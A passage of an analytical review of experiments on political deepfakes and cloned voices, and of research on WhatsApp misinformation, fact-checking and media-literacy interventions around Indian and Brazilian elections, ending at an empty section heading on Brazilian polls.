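In autumn 2020, Barari, Lucas and Munger showed 5,724 Americans a mock Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary (*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, 2025). Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, audio, text or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing extra. The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to Washington University in St. Louis (*Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*).

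The video also made people like Warren less. An earlier draft, which the journalism site Nieman Lab quoted, reports that the video lowered feelings towards her by 4.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with no scandal. That effect was 2.9 points larger than the text's. The draft treats the difference as null because it narrowly missed statistical significance. But the margin of error puts the difference anywhere from roughly zero to six points, so the experiment could not rule out that video did considerably more harm than text.

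In a follow-up task, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos, and their success depended heavily on the content. Only 21% recognised a deepfake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. Party loyalty affected judgments of genuine footage more than of fakes. For example, 81% of Republicans but only 58% of Democrats correctly judged a real clip of Trump urging caution about Covid-19 to be genuine.

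In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), Gillian Murphy and colleagues tested what an amateur could do by having a first-year undergraduate make the most convincing fakes he could with tools he found online. The fakes targeted Simon Harris, Ireland's deputy prime minister, and the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald. Each of the 443 participants got an invented scandal about one politician, as text, audio or video, and a true story about the other. Those who got the true story about Harris could therefore serve as a comparison group for those who got the fake one.

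Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6% of people who read an invented story said they remembered the event, compared with 14% for both audio and ordinary video, and 25% for a better video made with a paid service.

The effect on voting was less consistent. Willingness to vote for Harris fell by 31% after the fake audio and by 23% after the paid video, while willingness to vote for McDonald did not change. The paper's own abstract gives the largest fall as 20%, so the two accounts may calculate it differently. Both figures describe a fall in how strongly people agreed that they would vote for Harris, not the share of his supporters he lost. If the researchers divided participants evenly, only about 55 people received each version of each story, so chance could account for much of the gap between the two politicians, and between the audio and the video.

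Cheapfakes, which are made with simple editing, can be about as believable as AI-generated deepfakes. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, tested political cheapfakes and deepfakes in separate experiments and found neither more believable than the same disinformation in other forms. The wide spread of the Amit Shah cheapfake in 2024 is consistent with this.

### Damage without belief

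People can think less of a politician after watching a clip they do not believe. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than 3,000 adults in 2021 in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, sympathising with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking immigrants. Other participants watched a genuine speech by the same politician.

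*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that viewers in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, yet still thought less of Pelosi and Buma afterwards. The politicians' own supporters changed their opinions most, since their opponents already rated them very low. The fakes did not change views on the issues, and Americans did not view the riot more favorably. Watching the clip twice damaged Pelosi's reputation further without making the clip more believable. Most of the damage in both countries had faded by the end of the week.

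Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, also measured belief in a clip separately from its effects. They showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a video of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission: the original, the original with a misleading caption, a cheapfake or a deepfake. Viewers rated the cheapfake and the deepfake low on credibility, yet both left them with a false belief. Only the deepfake also worsened their opinion of von der Leyen.

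Part of the explanation is that viewers can distrust a clip without thinking it is fake. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, asked 601 Americans to write down their thoughts after watching one of three Pelosi deepfakes. In the plausible one, she called for the parties to come closer together, and people who distrusted it mostly called her insincere, so they had accepted that she was speaking. Viewers of the two implausible fakes, in which she attacked her own party or praised the other, also doubted the footage. A low credibility score can therefore come from viewers who believe the clip is real.

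### Why the studies agree on credibility but not on harm

In most of these experiments, a deepfake is no more credible than the same lie in text, and less credible than a genuine video. The effects on the politician's reputation vary much more. One reason is that researchers often make the politician say something shocking, and the more shocking the words are, the fewer people believe them. Another experiment from the Amsterdam group, *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), compared a plausible fake of a prominent Democrat with implausible ones, using 1,187 participants in the United States and the Netherlands. Viewers found the plausible fake much more credible, but the implausible ones did more harm to the politician.

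Viewers who are unsure whether a clip is real may change their opinion in proportion to how likely they think it is to be real. Suppose a mild remark would lower someone's opinion of a politician by 5 points if it were real, and they think there is a 60% chance that it is. Their opinion might then fall by about 3 points. If an outrageous remark would lower it by 30 points and they think there is a 20% chance that it is real, their opinion might fall by 6 points, twice as much, even though they find the clip less credible.

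This explanation can't be complete, however. Some people in the 2021 experiment read a fact-check immediately after the fake. The fact-check made them less likely to believe the clip, but Petrova reports that it did not reduce the harm to the politician. Some of the harm seems to come from hearing the politician appear to say the words, even when people doubt the clip.

The comparison groups also differ. Barari and colleagues found harm when they compared people who saw the Warren video with people who saw no scandal, but no clear extra harm when they compared them with people who read the scandal as text. Hameleers and van der Meer's team compared each fake with a real speech by the same politician, so the effect they measured for the deepfake includes the effect of its invented message. The findings are compatible, since a false story can harm a politician, but so far there is only weak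 evidence that AI makes the story more harmful.

The choice of politician also matters, because a politician whom voters already dislike has less goodwill to lose. In an early Dutch experiment, reported in *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes?*, Dobber aimed a deepfake at particular groups of voters. Targeting strengthened the deepfake's effect, but in a much smaller subgroup than the researchers had expected.

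### Synthetic speeches against real ones

The design of the Utah Valley University experiment cannot show that deepfakes change votes, though it is likely to be read as proof that they do. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional housing-assistance measure. Each participant then watched a real or AI-generated video arguing for or against the measure and answered the question again. Opinions changed by about the same amount whether the video was real or AI-generated, and the study concludes that deepfakes influence voters "just as effectively as real media".

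Every participant watched a video, so the experiment could not show how much opinions would have changed without one. People often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, and the researchers measured the size of each change but ignored its direction. If one viewer moved two points towards the measure and another moved two points away, the average change would be two points, even though overall support had not changed. The results would therefore look the same if neither kind of video had persuaded anyone.

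The experiment is better evidence about detection. After learning that their video might be AI-generated, only 16.4% of those who had watched a synthetic one called it a deepfake, while 58.7% thought it was real. Across all participants, 19.3% answered "deepfake". If about half of them saw each kind, roughly 22% of those who watched a real video called it a deepfake, so people were, if anything, slightly more suspicious of the real videos.

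In *Unmasking political deception*, Solomon, Madsen and Zulato (2025) tested cloned voices in speeches meant to inspire. They showed 261 people either genuine campaign speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump or deepfakes of the two men. In some deepfakes, Biden delivered Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speech and Trump the Gettysburg Address, while in others they read speeches written by ChatGPT. The fakes and the real speeches produced similar levels of trust, empathy and inspiration. Viewers' politics explained about 25% of the variation in how authentic Biden seemed and 41% of the variation for Trump, while the kind of video explained less than 2%. With fewer than 100 people per group, the study could have missed modest differences. Still, it suggests that a cloned voice need not weaken a positive message, which is relevant to parties that pay for authorised clones.

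### Judging a voice by ear

Of the experiments on politicians, those on Warren and Harris tested fake audio separately from video. The audio deceived people or harmed the politician about as much as video did. But a professional actor voiced the Warren audio, so that experiment did not test a cloned voice.

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) compared actors with voice clones in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, a study they expanded until 2024. It had 2,215 recruited participants and mainly used real and invented speeches by Biden and Trump. Actors voiced the fakes in the first experiment, and a later one used voice clones and better lip-syncing. Another experiment did not mention fakes and asked participants only what came to mind, to see who would suspect one unprompted.

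| Format | Correct, actor's voice | Correct, cloned voice | Fakes suspected unprompted | Real speeches suspected unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 81% | 65% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32.4% | 6% |

Guessing would give about 50% in the two "correct" columns. People judged speeches less accurately from audio than from video, and cloned voices made both harder to judge. The two columns are not fully comparable, because participants in the first experiment learned the right answer after each clip. But when Groh and colleagues tested both kinds of voice in one experiment, people identified 83% of the deepfake videos voiced by actors and 72% of those with cloned voices.

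The two columns on the right are closer to the experience of someone who opens a WhatsApp voice note without expecting a fake. About one in eight listeners suspected the cloned audio, compared with one in twelve for real audio, so they told the two apart only slightly better than chance. A fake video had more clues, partly because the lip-syncing was imperfect, though better software may since have removed some of them.

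Groh and colleagues also tested an impersonator's voice laid over genuine footage. People recognised the impersonator about 85% of the time from audio alone but only about 75% when the real video accompanied it, because the footage made the voice seem more authentic. In 2024, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit's tipline received more clips of synthetic speech over real video than of any other type.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs, the service behind the fake Biden call, to clone the voices of 220 ordinary Americans. One group of listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one recording was a clone of the other speaker, they judged the voices to be the same about 80% of the time, but they rarely did so for different people with similar voices. A second group judged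 single recordings and correctly identified 61% of clones and 67% of real voices. They did better with longer clips, so a cloned speech may be easier to detect than a 30-second call.

In *VIPBench* (2026), listeners judged a clone and its source to be different people in 41% of responses, about twice the rate that Barrington and colleagues found. The two studies used different recordings and cloning software, and likeness varies a lot between systems. Neither used voices as familiar as Modi's. Familiarity might help listeners notice flaws in a clone, or it might lead them to recognise the voice at once and stop listening critically.

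People seem to be getting worse at telling real speech from fake. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) compared 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game with results from a similar game in 2021. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They attribute this to growing distrust of all recordings. Distrust alone would also have raised accuracy on fakes, because people who call more clips fake catch more of the fakes, so the fakes must also have become harder to recognise. The real recordings came from different collections in the two games, which may explain part of the fall.

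Clips from the commercial voice services fooled players most, and players identified only 61.3% of them. Native English speakers did no better than other players. That is mildly relevant to India, where many voters follow speeches in a second language, but all the clips were in English. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 listeners heard English or Mandarin clips and spotted 73% of the fakes, with no difference between the languages. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali.

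In some recent studies, listeners have done worse than guessing at telling synthetic speech from real speech. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), they scored below chance on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, relying on pauses, hesitations and emotion that synthetic voices now reproduce. Erscoi and Kinnunen also found below-chance detection of fully synthetic speech in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), though with only 47 participants. Those participants still rated the quality of real and synthetic recordings differently, so they seem to have heard a difference that they could not interpret.

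### Warnings and accuracy prompts

Several experiments also tested ways to protect people from fakes, with poor results. Barari and colleagues told some participants about the deepfake they had just seen, taught some about media literacy and prompted some to think about accuracy. These measures sometimes helped, but only modestly. In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, media literacy tips had almost no effect. Mai and colleagues found that playing people examples of fake speech beforehand made them only slightly better at detecting it.

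A warning can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling real speeches from fake ones. Groh and colleagues showed some participants an obvious deepfake before the other clips. Suspicion of fake speeches rose by 7.4 percentage points, and suspicion of real ones rose by 6.3. A similar warning during a campaign would reduce trust in real recordings nearly as much as in fake ones.

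Practice with feedback may work better. Players in Müller and Choong's game learned the answer after every clip. They were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, though this may be because better players stayed longer. Groh and colleagues cite a study of 94 people in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 points, a much larger gain than the bigger experiments found. Knowing about deepfakes did not help in Utah, where people who called themselves extremely familiar with them were right 40.5% of the time and those who called themselves not at all familiar were right 41.9%.

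### From the laboratory to a WhatsApp group

Experiments probably overstate a clip's average effect on people who receive it on their phones, because participants have to attend to it. Barrington and colleagues made listeners play each recording to the end before answering, while a WhatsApp user may skip a voice note after two seconds.

Experiments may also understate the effect in other ways. Participants usually see a fake once, from a stranger, while a WhatsApp user may get it several times from relatives and neighbours. Many of the fakes are also old. Barari and colleagues made theirs in 2020, and the Pelosi and Buma clips date from 2021 and used voice actors. The cloned voices of 2026 might deceive more participants, but they would not necessarily persuade more, because even people who doubted the older fakes changed their opinion of the politicians.

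Researchers usually question participants within minutes of exposure and have to tell them the truth afterwards, which limits what the experiments can show about lasting effects. Murphy and colleagues questioned 300 people a week after telling them the stories were false and found no remaining change in beliefs or memories. The result shows that the correction worked, but not whether the effect would have faded without it. The study of Pelosi and Buma is more informative because it followed people over several days. It suggests that a clip released a month before an election would do little damage by polling day. A clip released two days before the vote, like the fake call in Slovakia, would have less time to fade.

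The politicians in these experiments are also unusually famous. Most Americans had made up their minds about Pelosi, Biden and Trump long ago, so a clip could do little to change their opinions. Indian voters may know almost nothing about a candidate for their state assembly, and a forged recording could be the most memorable thing they hear about her. But cloning her voice wouldn't make the forgery more convincing to voters who don't know it, since a forger could use any voice.

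Stating an intention to vote for someone costs nothing, and none of these experiments checked whether participants later voted differently.

### The missing Indian experiment

In the closest Indian study, Neyazi, Tan and Kuru had 1,627 people read news stories during the 2024 campaign about parties' growing use of deepfakes. Reading that an opposing party was using them did not make people more polarised in their views of the coalitions, parties or leaders, but nobody in the experiment heard a cloned voice. *Preaching to the converted* reports an experiment on campaign misinformation, run within a representative post-election survey in India, that used written scenarios without AI media.

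Authorised clones that speak the voter's language are also untested, although Indian parties spent far more effort on them than forgers spent on fakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) asked Americans their opinion of campaigns using flattering synthetic recordings of their own candidates, but described the practice without playing a recording. *I was never in the AIRA* (2025) used AI to alter the voices of two well-known Northern Irish politicians and played the altered voices to some of its 636 participants. The changes made the politicians seem less charismatic and less credible. The experiment is a poor model for Modi's dubbed speeches because it altered familiar voices, whereas a good clone preserves them. But it suggests that a bad clone could reduce a politician's support.

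*Generative AI for Video Translation*, by Wahid, Han and colleagues, compared AI and human translations of marketing videos. Viewers rated the language differently, but their intention to engage with the company did not differ significantly.

These studies leave open whether a Tamil speaker who hears Modi in fluent Tamil likes him more than one who hears him in Hindi with subtitles. If she does, it may be because she understands him better, which an ordinary interpreter could also achieve. An experiment could separate the effect of the cloned voice from that of better understanding by randomly assigning voters to the Hindi speech with subtitles, a dub by a human interpreter, a dub in Modi's cloned voice, or no speech. The difference between the two dubs would be the effect of the clone.

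Phone calls would be easier to test because parties decide who receives them. India publishes results booth by booth, so if iToConnect had excluded voters at a random selection of polling booths from its AI calls in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh, researchers could have compared turnout and votes at those booths with the rest.

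## Earlier studies of misinformation on WhatsApp

Researchers had been studying false content on WhatsApp for about six years before political parties called Indian voters using cloned voices. They mostly studied images, which people can label quickly and software can match. They also ran field experiments with Indian voters, some during real campaigns. Research on deepfakes still lacks such experiments.

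### False images around two elections

The first large collections came from groups that anyone could join through invitation links their administrators had posted online. For *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp*, Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) used such links to join more than 400 political groups in Brazil around its 2018 election and more than 5,000 in India around its 2019 election.

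The researchers looked for false images in three ways. They first used perceptual hashing, which turns a picture into a string of 256 bits that barely changes when someone crops or captions the picture, to match images from the groups against about 120,000 that fact-checkers had already examined. They also ran the images through Google's reverse image search and followed any result that led to a fact-checking site. For India only, three journalists labelled another 2,500 images by hand. Together these methods identified 135 false images in Brazil, which users had posted 2,209 times, and 897 in India, posted 57,766 times.

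The researchers collected about 34,000 images in Brazil and 810,000 in India. If those totals count every posting, known false images made up roughly 7% of the posts in each country. The true share must have been higher, because their methods missed some false images, and they could not estimate how many. Garimella and Eckles studied Indian groups from the same election and estimated the share at about 13%.

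Popular images were false more often. The journalists labelled 2,500 images, the 2,000 most shared and 500 chosen at random, and found that 605 (24%) were false. For Brazil, the dataset paper cites a finding that 88% of the most popular images in the last month before the vote were fake or misleading. This figure and the 7% figure can both be right for the same campaign, because the 7% covers everything people posted, not just the few most popular images.

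Reis, Melo and colleagues found that users in both countries kept posting false images in large numbers after well-known fact-checkers had debunked them (*Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?*, 2020).

Public political groups are not typical of WhatsApp, but surveys in India and Brazil found that at least one in six users belonged to one, according to *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan* (2020). In a 2022 study, Chauchard and Garimella looked at a different kind of group, those run by the parties themselves. They joined more than 500 with the administrators' permission and labelled over 40,000 images. They found surprisingly little misinformation or hate speech, and most of the images showed party workers' routine activities.

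### Viral messages in a Jharkhand village

In the summer of 2023, 31 men from a village of about 9,000 people in the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand donated messages from 164 of their WhatsApp groups. The fieldworker who recruited them had grown up in the village and mostly approached people he knew. *Deciphering Viral Trends in Everyday WhatsApp Use in Rural India* (Garimella, Nayak and Vashistha) reports that the groups carried 53,389 messages in two months. A fact-checker from the village examined about 600 that WhatsApp had marked "Forwarded many times".

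*Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) compares the same Indian data with data donated by Indonesian students and by Colombians who had signed up to take part in research.

| Country | Donors | Viral messages | False | False and already fact-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 31 | 604 | 158 (26%) | 60 |
| Indonesia | 74 | 177 | 53 (30%) | 17 |
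| Colombia | 75 | 610 | 64 (10%) | 20 |

The samples differ so much that the gaps between countries may reflect who took part. The Indian donors were all Hindu men, mostly in their twenties, although about 30% of the villagers were Muslim. Many of the Colombians were well educated and left-leaning.

The 26% applies only to viral messages, which were about 1% of what the village groups carried. The 158 false viral messages were therefore about three in every 1,000 messages, or five per donor over two months. Other messages may have been false without going viral, but, as Garimella and colleagues warn, the 26% does not mean that a quarter of what these men read was untrue.

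False messages about politics and religion dominated in the village. About 44% of them were hostile to Muslims, and one repeated the "Love Jihad" myth that also appeared among the AI images of 2024. In Indonesia, the most common subject was health, including a claim that raw papaya juice cures dengue fever. In Colombia, it was politics. Caste and religious groups made up 13% of the groups but supplied 40% of the village's viral messages. Roughly a fifth of the viral messages openly supported the BJP, although the fieldworker had not sought out its supporters.

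Nearly half of the false messages in each country were videos. In the village, only 3% of all messages were videos, while 28% were images and 69% were text. A forger who wanted to put a cloned voice over real footage in 2024 was therefore using a format already common in false viral messages. The village count includes only those three formats, so it has no data on voice notes.

The annotators read the replies to all 275 false messages in the three countries and found that group members had corrected at most two of them. Fact-checkers had already debunked about a third of those messages, some of them every year since 2016. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the fact-checks never reached these groups, since none of the viral messages contained one.

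### Voice notes in Brazil

The closest precedent for cloned audio is a study of about 20,000 audio messages from 330 public groups in Brazil. In that study, according to *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan*, recordings containing misinformation spread further than harmless or unchecked ones.

This is suggestive, but it may partly reflect how the researchers identified false recordings. Fact-checkers are more likely to examine a voice note that has already spread widely, so false ones that spread little would have gone unchecked. False audio would then appear to travel further even if listeners shared true and false recordings equally.

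Most forgers at the time also could not clone a voice well. A false voice note generally had an unknown speaker or, at best, an impersonator, so people were unlikely to have forwarded it because they recognised the voice. The study therefore shows that false stories could spread through WhatsApp groups as audio, but not whether a famous voice would spread them further.

### Going without WhatsApp media

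Counting false messages cannot show how they affected the people who received them, so some researchers have surveyed the same people over time. *Don't Talk to Strangers* used a two-wave survey of Brazilian internet users during the Covid-19 pandemic and found that people in WhatsApp groups with strangers became more misinformed between the waves. The groups may not have caused this change, because people who join political groups full of strangers may already be moving towards the beliefs that circulate there.

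Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to receive less media. They recruited 773 Brazilian WhatsApp users through Facebook advertisements in September 2022, shortly before the presidential election. Cutting people off from WhatsApp was impractical because Brazilians depend on it. Instead, the researchers paid the treatment group to switch off automatic downloads of images, video and audio, and not to open any, for about three weeks, ending three days after the vote. The comparison group did the same for only three days. Participants sent weekly screenshots of the app's storage page, which would show whether they had downloaded media.

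A few days after the election, the researchers showed all participants eight news stories, four true and four false, and asked which they had seen before and which they believed. Participants also rated voters of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and gave their views on issues such as abortion and gun control.

The treatment group recalled fewer false rumours than the comparison group, by 0.38 standard deviations, according to *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps*, an account by CSMaP, the New York University research centre behind the study. If recall followed a bell curve, the average person in the treatment group remembered less false news than about 65% of the comparison group. Recall of true news also fell, though by less. But the treatment group was no better at telling true stories from false ones, no less polarised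 and no happier.

The average combined two opposite changes. People who had been getting political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while people who rarely got any became worse. This is plausible, since WhatsApp may have been light users' main source of news, including corrections. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and an unplanned split of a sample this size can produce patterns by chance.

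The sample was also too small to detect subtle effects on attitudes. With roughly 700 people in two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about ±0.15 standard deviations. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations would likely go undetected, although it could matter in a very close election.

A second experiment addressed this by covering three countries in 2024: India and South Africa before their national elections in the spring, and Brazil before its local elections in the autumn. Ventura and Tucker (2025), in *Deactivation Experiments*, report that 2,426 people enrolled and 2,220 finished, 653 of them in India. Some of the treated participants avoided WhatsApp media, as in the first experiment, and others used the app for only a few minutes a day. Both treatments lasted four weeks, with the same three-day comparison groups. Ventura (2024), in *Misinformation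 Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, reports that participants could earn $15 for completing the surveys and sending screenshots, and that those in the treatment groups could earn another $45 for keeping to the rules.

The resulting paper, *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, gives the daily limit as 10 minutes and reports much the same pattern. Participants saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political arguments, but they also kept up less well with political news. Their political attitudes did not change, and they did not get better at judging which stories were true. Unlike participants in the first Brazilian experiment, they felt better, especially when they replaced WhatsApp with time offline. Ventura's early results from India had included an effect on prejudice between identity groups, but the paper's abstract does not mention it. With the three countries combined,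 the margin of error on a simple comparison falls to about 0.08 standard deviations, so the experiments are less likely to have missed an average effect large enough to matter in most seats.

The Indian part of this experiment is the closest thing to a test of WhatsApp's influence on the 2024 general election. For four weeks of the campaign, some voters received far fewer images, videos and voice notes from the parties, including any made with AI. Their attitudes ended up about the same as everyone else's. If cloned voices on WhatsApp had been persuading large numbers of voters, avoiding them should have made some difference to those attitudes.

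The experiment remains an indirect test. Treated participants still heard from relatives and neighbours who had seen everything, so it measures the effect of one person opting out, not a whole village. Four weeks may also be too short to undo beliefs built up over years. The participants had answered an advertisement on a Meta platform and agreed to send screenshots of their phones, which probably excluded many rural voters. The treatment also did not stop phone calls in cloned voices, which went out over the ordinary telephone network.

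### False claims that moved only the party's own voters

Most false campaign messages in India link a rival to a religious grievance, as the fake Kamal Nath recording about a mosque did. In *Preaching to the converted*, Daxecker and Prasad tested whether such a claim wins over new voters or only stirs up a party's existing supporters. They surveyed 2,885 voters in person after the 2021 state election in West Bengal, almost all of them in Bengali.

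The test used a false claim that a politician had actually made. The Hindu festival Durga Puja sometimes coincides with Muharram, an important period for Muslims, and both involve street processions. The state government, led by Mamata Banerjee's Trinamool Congress, had planned the routes so that both could go ahead. But Yogi Adityanath, a senior BJP leader, said Banerjee allowed the Muslim processions and blocked the Hindu ones. Some respondents heard a newspaper report of his claim. Others heard the reverse accusation from Abbas Siddiqui, leader of the Indian Secular Front, a small party seeking Muslim votes. In two further groups, the interviewer added that an independent investigation had found the accusation false. A comparison group heard only that the processions sometimes overlap.

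Everyone then said whom the government should help when that happened. Neither claim changed the answers of voters or Hindus as a whole, and in every group, nearly nine in ten or more wanted equal treatment. But the effect among BJP voters was large.

| What BJP voters heard | Share who said the government should help Hindus |
|---|---|
| Only that processions sometimes overlap | 9.5% |
| Adityanath's false claim | 31.2% |
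| Adityanath's claim with a correction | 9.4% |
| Siddiqui's false claim | 22.2% |
| Siddiqui's claim with a correction | 12.3% |

Siddiqui accused the government of favouring Hindus, yet the accusation also made BJP voters more likely to want Hindus favoured. Much of the effect seems to have come from raising the subject, whatever the claim said. Consistent with this, Adityanath's claim did not change what voters in general believed the government was doing. Similarly, in some of the deepfake experiments, people changed their opinion of a politician without believing the clip.

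The BJP had hoped to use such claims to attract Hindus who voted for other parties, but they were the group whose opinions did not change. A false claim can still help a party by getting its supporters to the polls, but the survey measured opinions on a policy after the election, so it could not test effects on turnout or votes.

The correction erased nearly all of the effect, even among the party's own supporters, which the researchers had not expected. But respondents heard it in person from an interviewer moments after the claim, whereas the Jharkhand groups almost never received a correction.

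### Training and corrections from friends

Teaching people to check claims themselves could make up for missing corrections. Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested this on 1,224 people in Bihar during the 2019 general election. Trainers spent an hour with each person in the treatment group, explaining why claims need checking and demonstrating two ways to do it, and left a flyer of tips. On average, the training did not make people significantly better at identifying false stories. Supporters of the ruling party became worse at spotting false stories that suited their side, perhaps because being told to doubt such stories made them defensive.

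A later programme in the same state worked. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. Over 14 weeks, pupils in the treatment villages attended four 90-minute classes on health misinformation, with homework in between, while those in the comparison villages learned conversational English. A state government agency offered both as official courses.

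The pupils who took the misinformation classes were 0.32 standard deviations better at telling true from false items and at deciding what to share. That puts the average trained pupil ahead of about 63% of the comparison group. The trained pupils also relied less on alternative medicine for serious illnesses. When the researchers questioned 2,059 of the pupils again four months later, the advantage in telling true from false was still 0.26. The trained pupils were also 0.31 standard deviations better at telling true from false political news, which the classes had never covered. Their parents had improved as well.

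Amar and colleagues write that every earlier test of media literacy training in poorer countries had found no effect. Their training differed from Badrinathan's in so many ways that it is hard to say which differences mattered. It lasted six hours instead of one, was spread over months, and was taught by a teacher in a classroom of friends. The pupils were also younger and perhaps less attached to a political party. Only one in ten owned a mobile phone, so most were learning to judge messages before they had their own WhatsApp account.

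The classes improved pupils' knowledge more than their behaviour. Overall, they did not make pupils more willing to act against misinformation, although boys became somewhat more willing. Badrinathan told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that speaking up has different social consequences for girls.

Correcting false claims does seem to work when people do it. In an online experiment with about 5,100 Indians, Badrinathan and Chauchard (2023) showed participants false claims in a chat, some followed by a correction from another member. The corrections substantially reduced belief in the claims, and citing a source made little difference. But Amar and colleagues note that the participants were urban, English-speaking internet users. Written tips on spotting false news had also helped similar Indians, but a version that fieldworkers delivered face to face had no effect.

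A friend may also be the best person to spread a fact-check. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites research finding that users were much more willing to pass one on when it came from someone close to them. But it is hard to get anyone to start, and Garimella and colleagues point to the awkwardness of contradicting someone in front of a group, particularly an elder or a person of higher standing.

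*Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* found that people who regularly received fact-checks over a long period became better at recognising new false claims, especially if they were paid to read or listen to them. Short text messages and podcasts with an empathetic tone worked best. The fact-checks had a limited effect on people's wider news habits.

### From forwarded images to familiar voices

Several of these findings should also apply to cloned voices because they concern WhatsApp groups and their members. Members of a caste group will probably contradict a cloned voice as rarely as they contradicted false images. A forged speech that stirs religious grievance will probably appeal most to voters who already support the party it helps. Reducing people's exposure to WhatsApp media, including voice notes, did not change their attitudes in any of the three countries where researchers tested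 it.

Researchers who interviewed Indian and Indonesian users found that they relied more on who had sent a message than on whether it was credible. A forwarded image has a sender, often a cousin or a neighbour, but usually no identifiable author. A cloned voice may change how people judge where a message came from, because it adds an apparent speaker whom they can also trust or distrust. When a cousin forwards a clone of Rahul Gandhi's voice, the listener has both the cousin's judgment and what seems to be a statement from Gandhi himself.

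In the American experiment with the fake Elizabeth Warren scandal, this second source added little, since the audio deceived about as many people as the text. It may have added more in the Irish experiment, where more listeners than readers remembered the invented event. Neither experiment presented the message as coming from someone participants knew. Nobody seems to have tested a cloned voice of a person the listener has met, such as a village council head or the group's administrator. Such a clone would draw on the personal trust that seems to matter most on WhatsApp, and it would be easy to make because the person's voice notes to the group would supply the sample.

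Cloned voices could also weaken the defences that worked against images. Many false images were old photographs with new captions, so a reverse image search, which Badrinathan's trainers taught in Bihar, could find the original. Ordinary users have no equivalent search for voice notes, and a newly generated clip has no original to find. The hashing that matched images in 2019 also fails on new clips, because it can only match a clip that a fact-checker has already examined. In the village, 60 of the 158 false messages were old enough for someone to have debunked them. If a forger made a new recording for each constituency, in its own dialect, fact-checkers would have to start from nothing each time.

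## Surveys of exposure and trust, and false claims that real recordings are fake

Researchers can also ask voters whether a political deepfake has ever fooled them. The answers suggest far more contact with deepfakes than the counts of WhatsApp messages do, but they are weak evidence because people miss good fakes and suspect genuine recordings. That suspicion can help a politician, who may escape blame for something he really said by calling the recording a fake.

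### The 22% figure for India

The most quoted survey result from the 2024 election is that 22% of Indians had recently come across a political deepfake that they at first believed. It comes from McAfee, an American security software company that was then promoting a tool for detecting deepfake audio. According to Firstpost, the research firm MSI-ACI surveyed 7,000 consumers in seven countries for the study in January and February 2024. If it divided them evenly, about 1,000 were Indian.

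McAfee's own text reports the share of Indians who had believed a political deepfake in two incompatible ways. Digital Terminal's *McAfee Research Reveals 1 in 4 Indians Encounter Political Deepfakes* first gives it as 22% of all Indians surveyed, but later lists the same 22% among the answers of people who had encountered a deepfake scam or fallen for one. Only 38% of respondents had encountered such a scam, and 18% called themselves victims. If the detailed list is right, between 8% and 12% of all respondents had believed a political deepfake, depending on how far those two groups overlap. Journalists generally repeated the larger figure, as Outlook India's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections* did.

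The survey also ended about two months before voting began. McAfee's release mentions the fake videos of Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh, but those appeared in April, so respondents could not have had them in mind. The same survey produced almost the same figure, 23%, in the United States, where the campaign was at a different stage, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *McAfee study reveals concerns about the impact of AI-generated deepfakes*. The question may therefore have measured a general impression of deepfakes more than contact with particular clips. McAfee, which has a commercial interest because it sells detection, added that true exposure was probably "much higher".

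### Brazilian polls before the 2026 election

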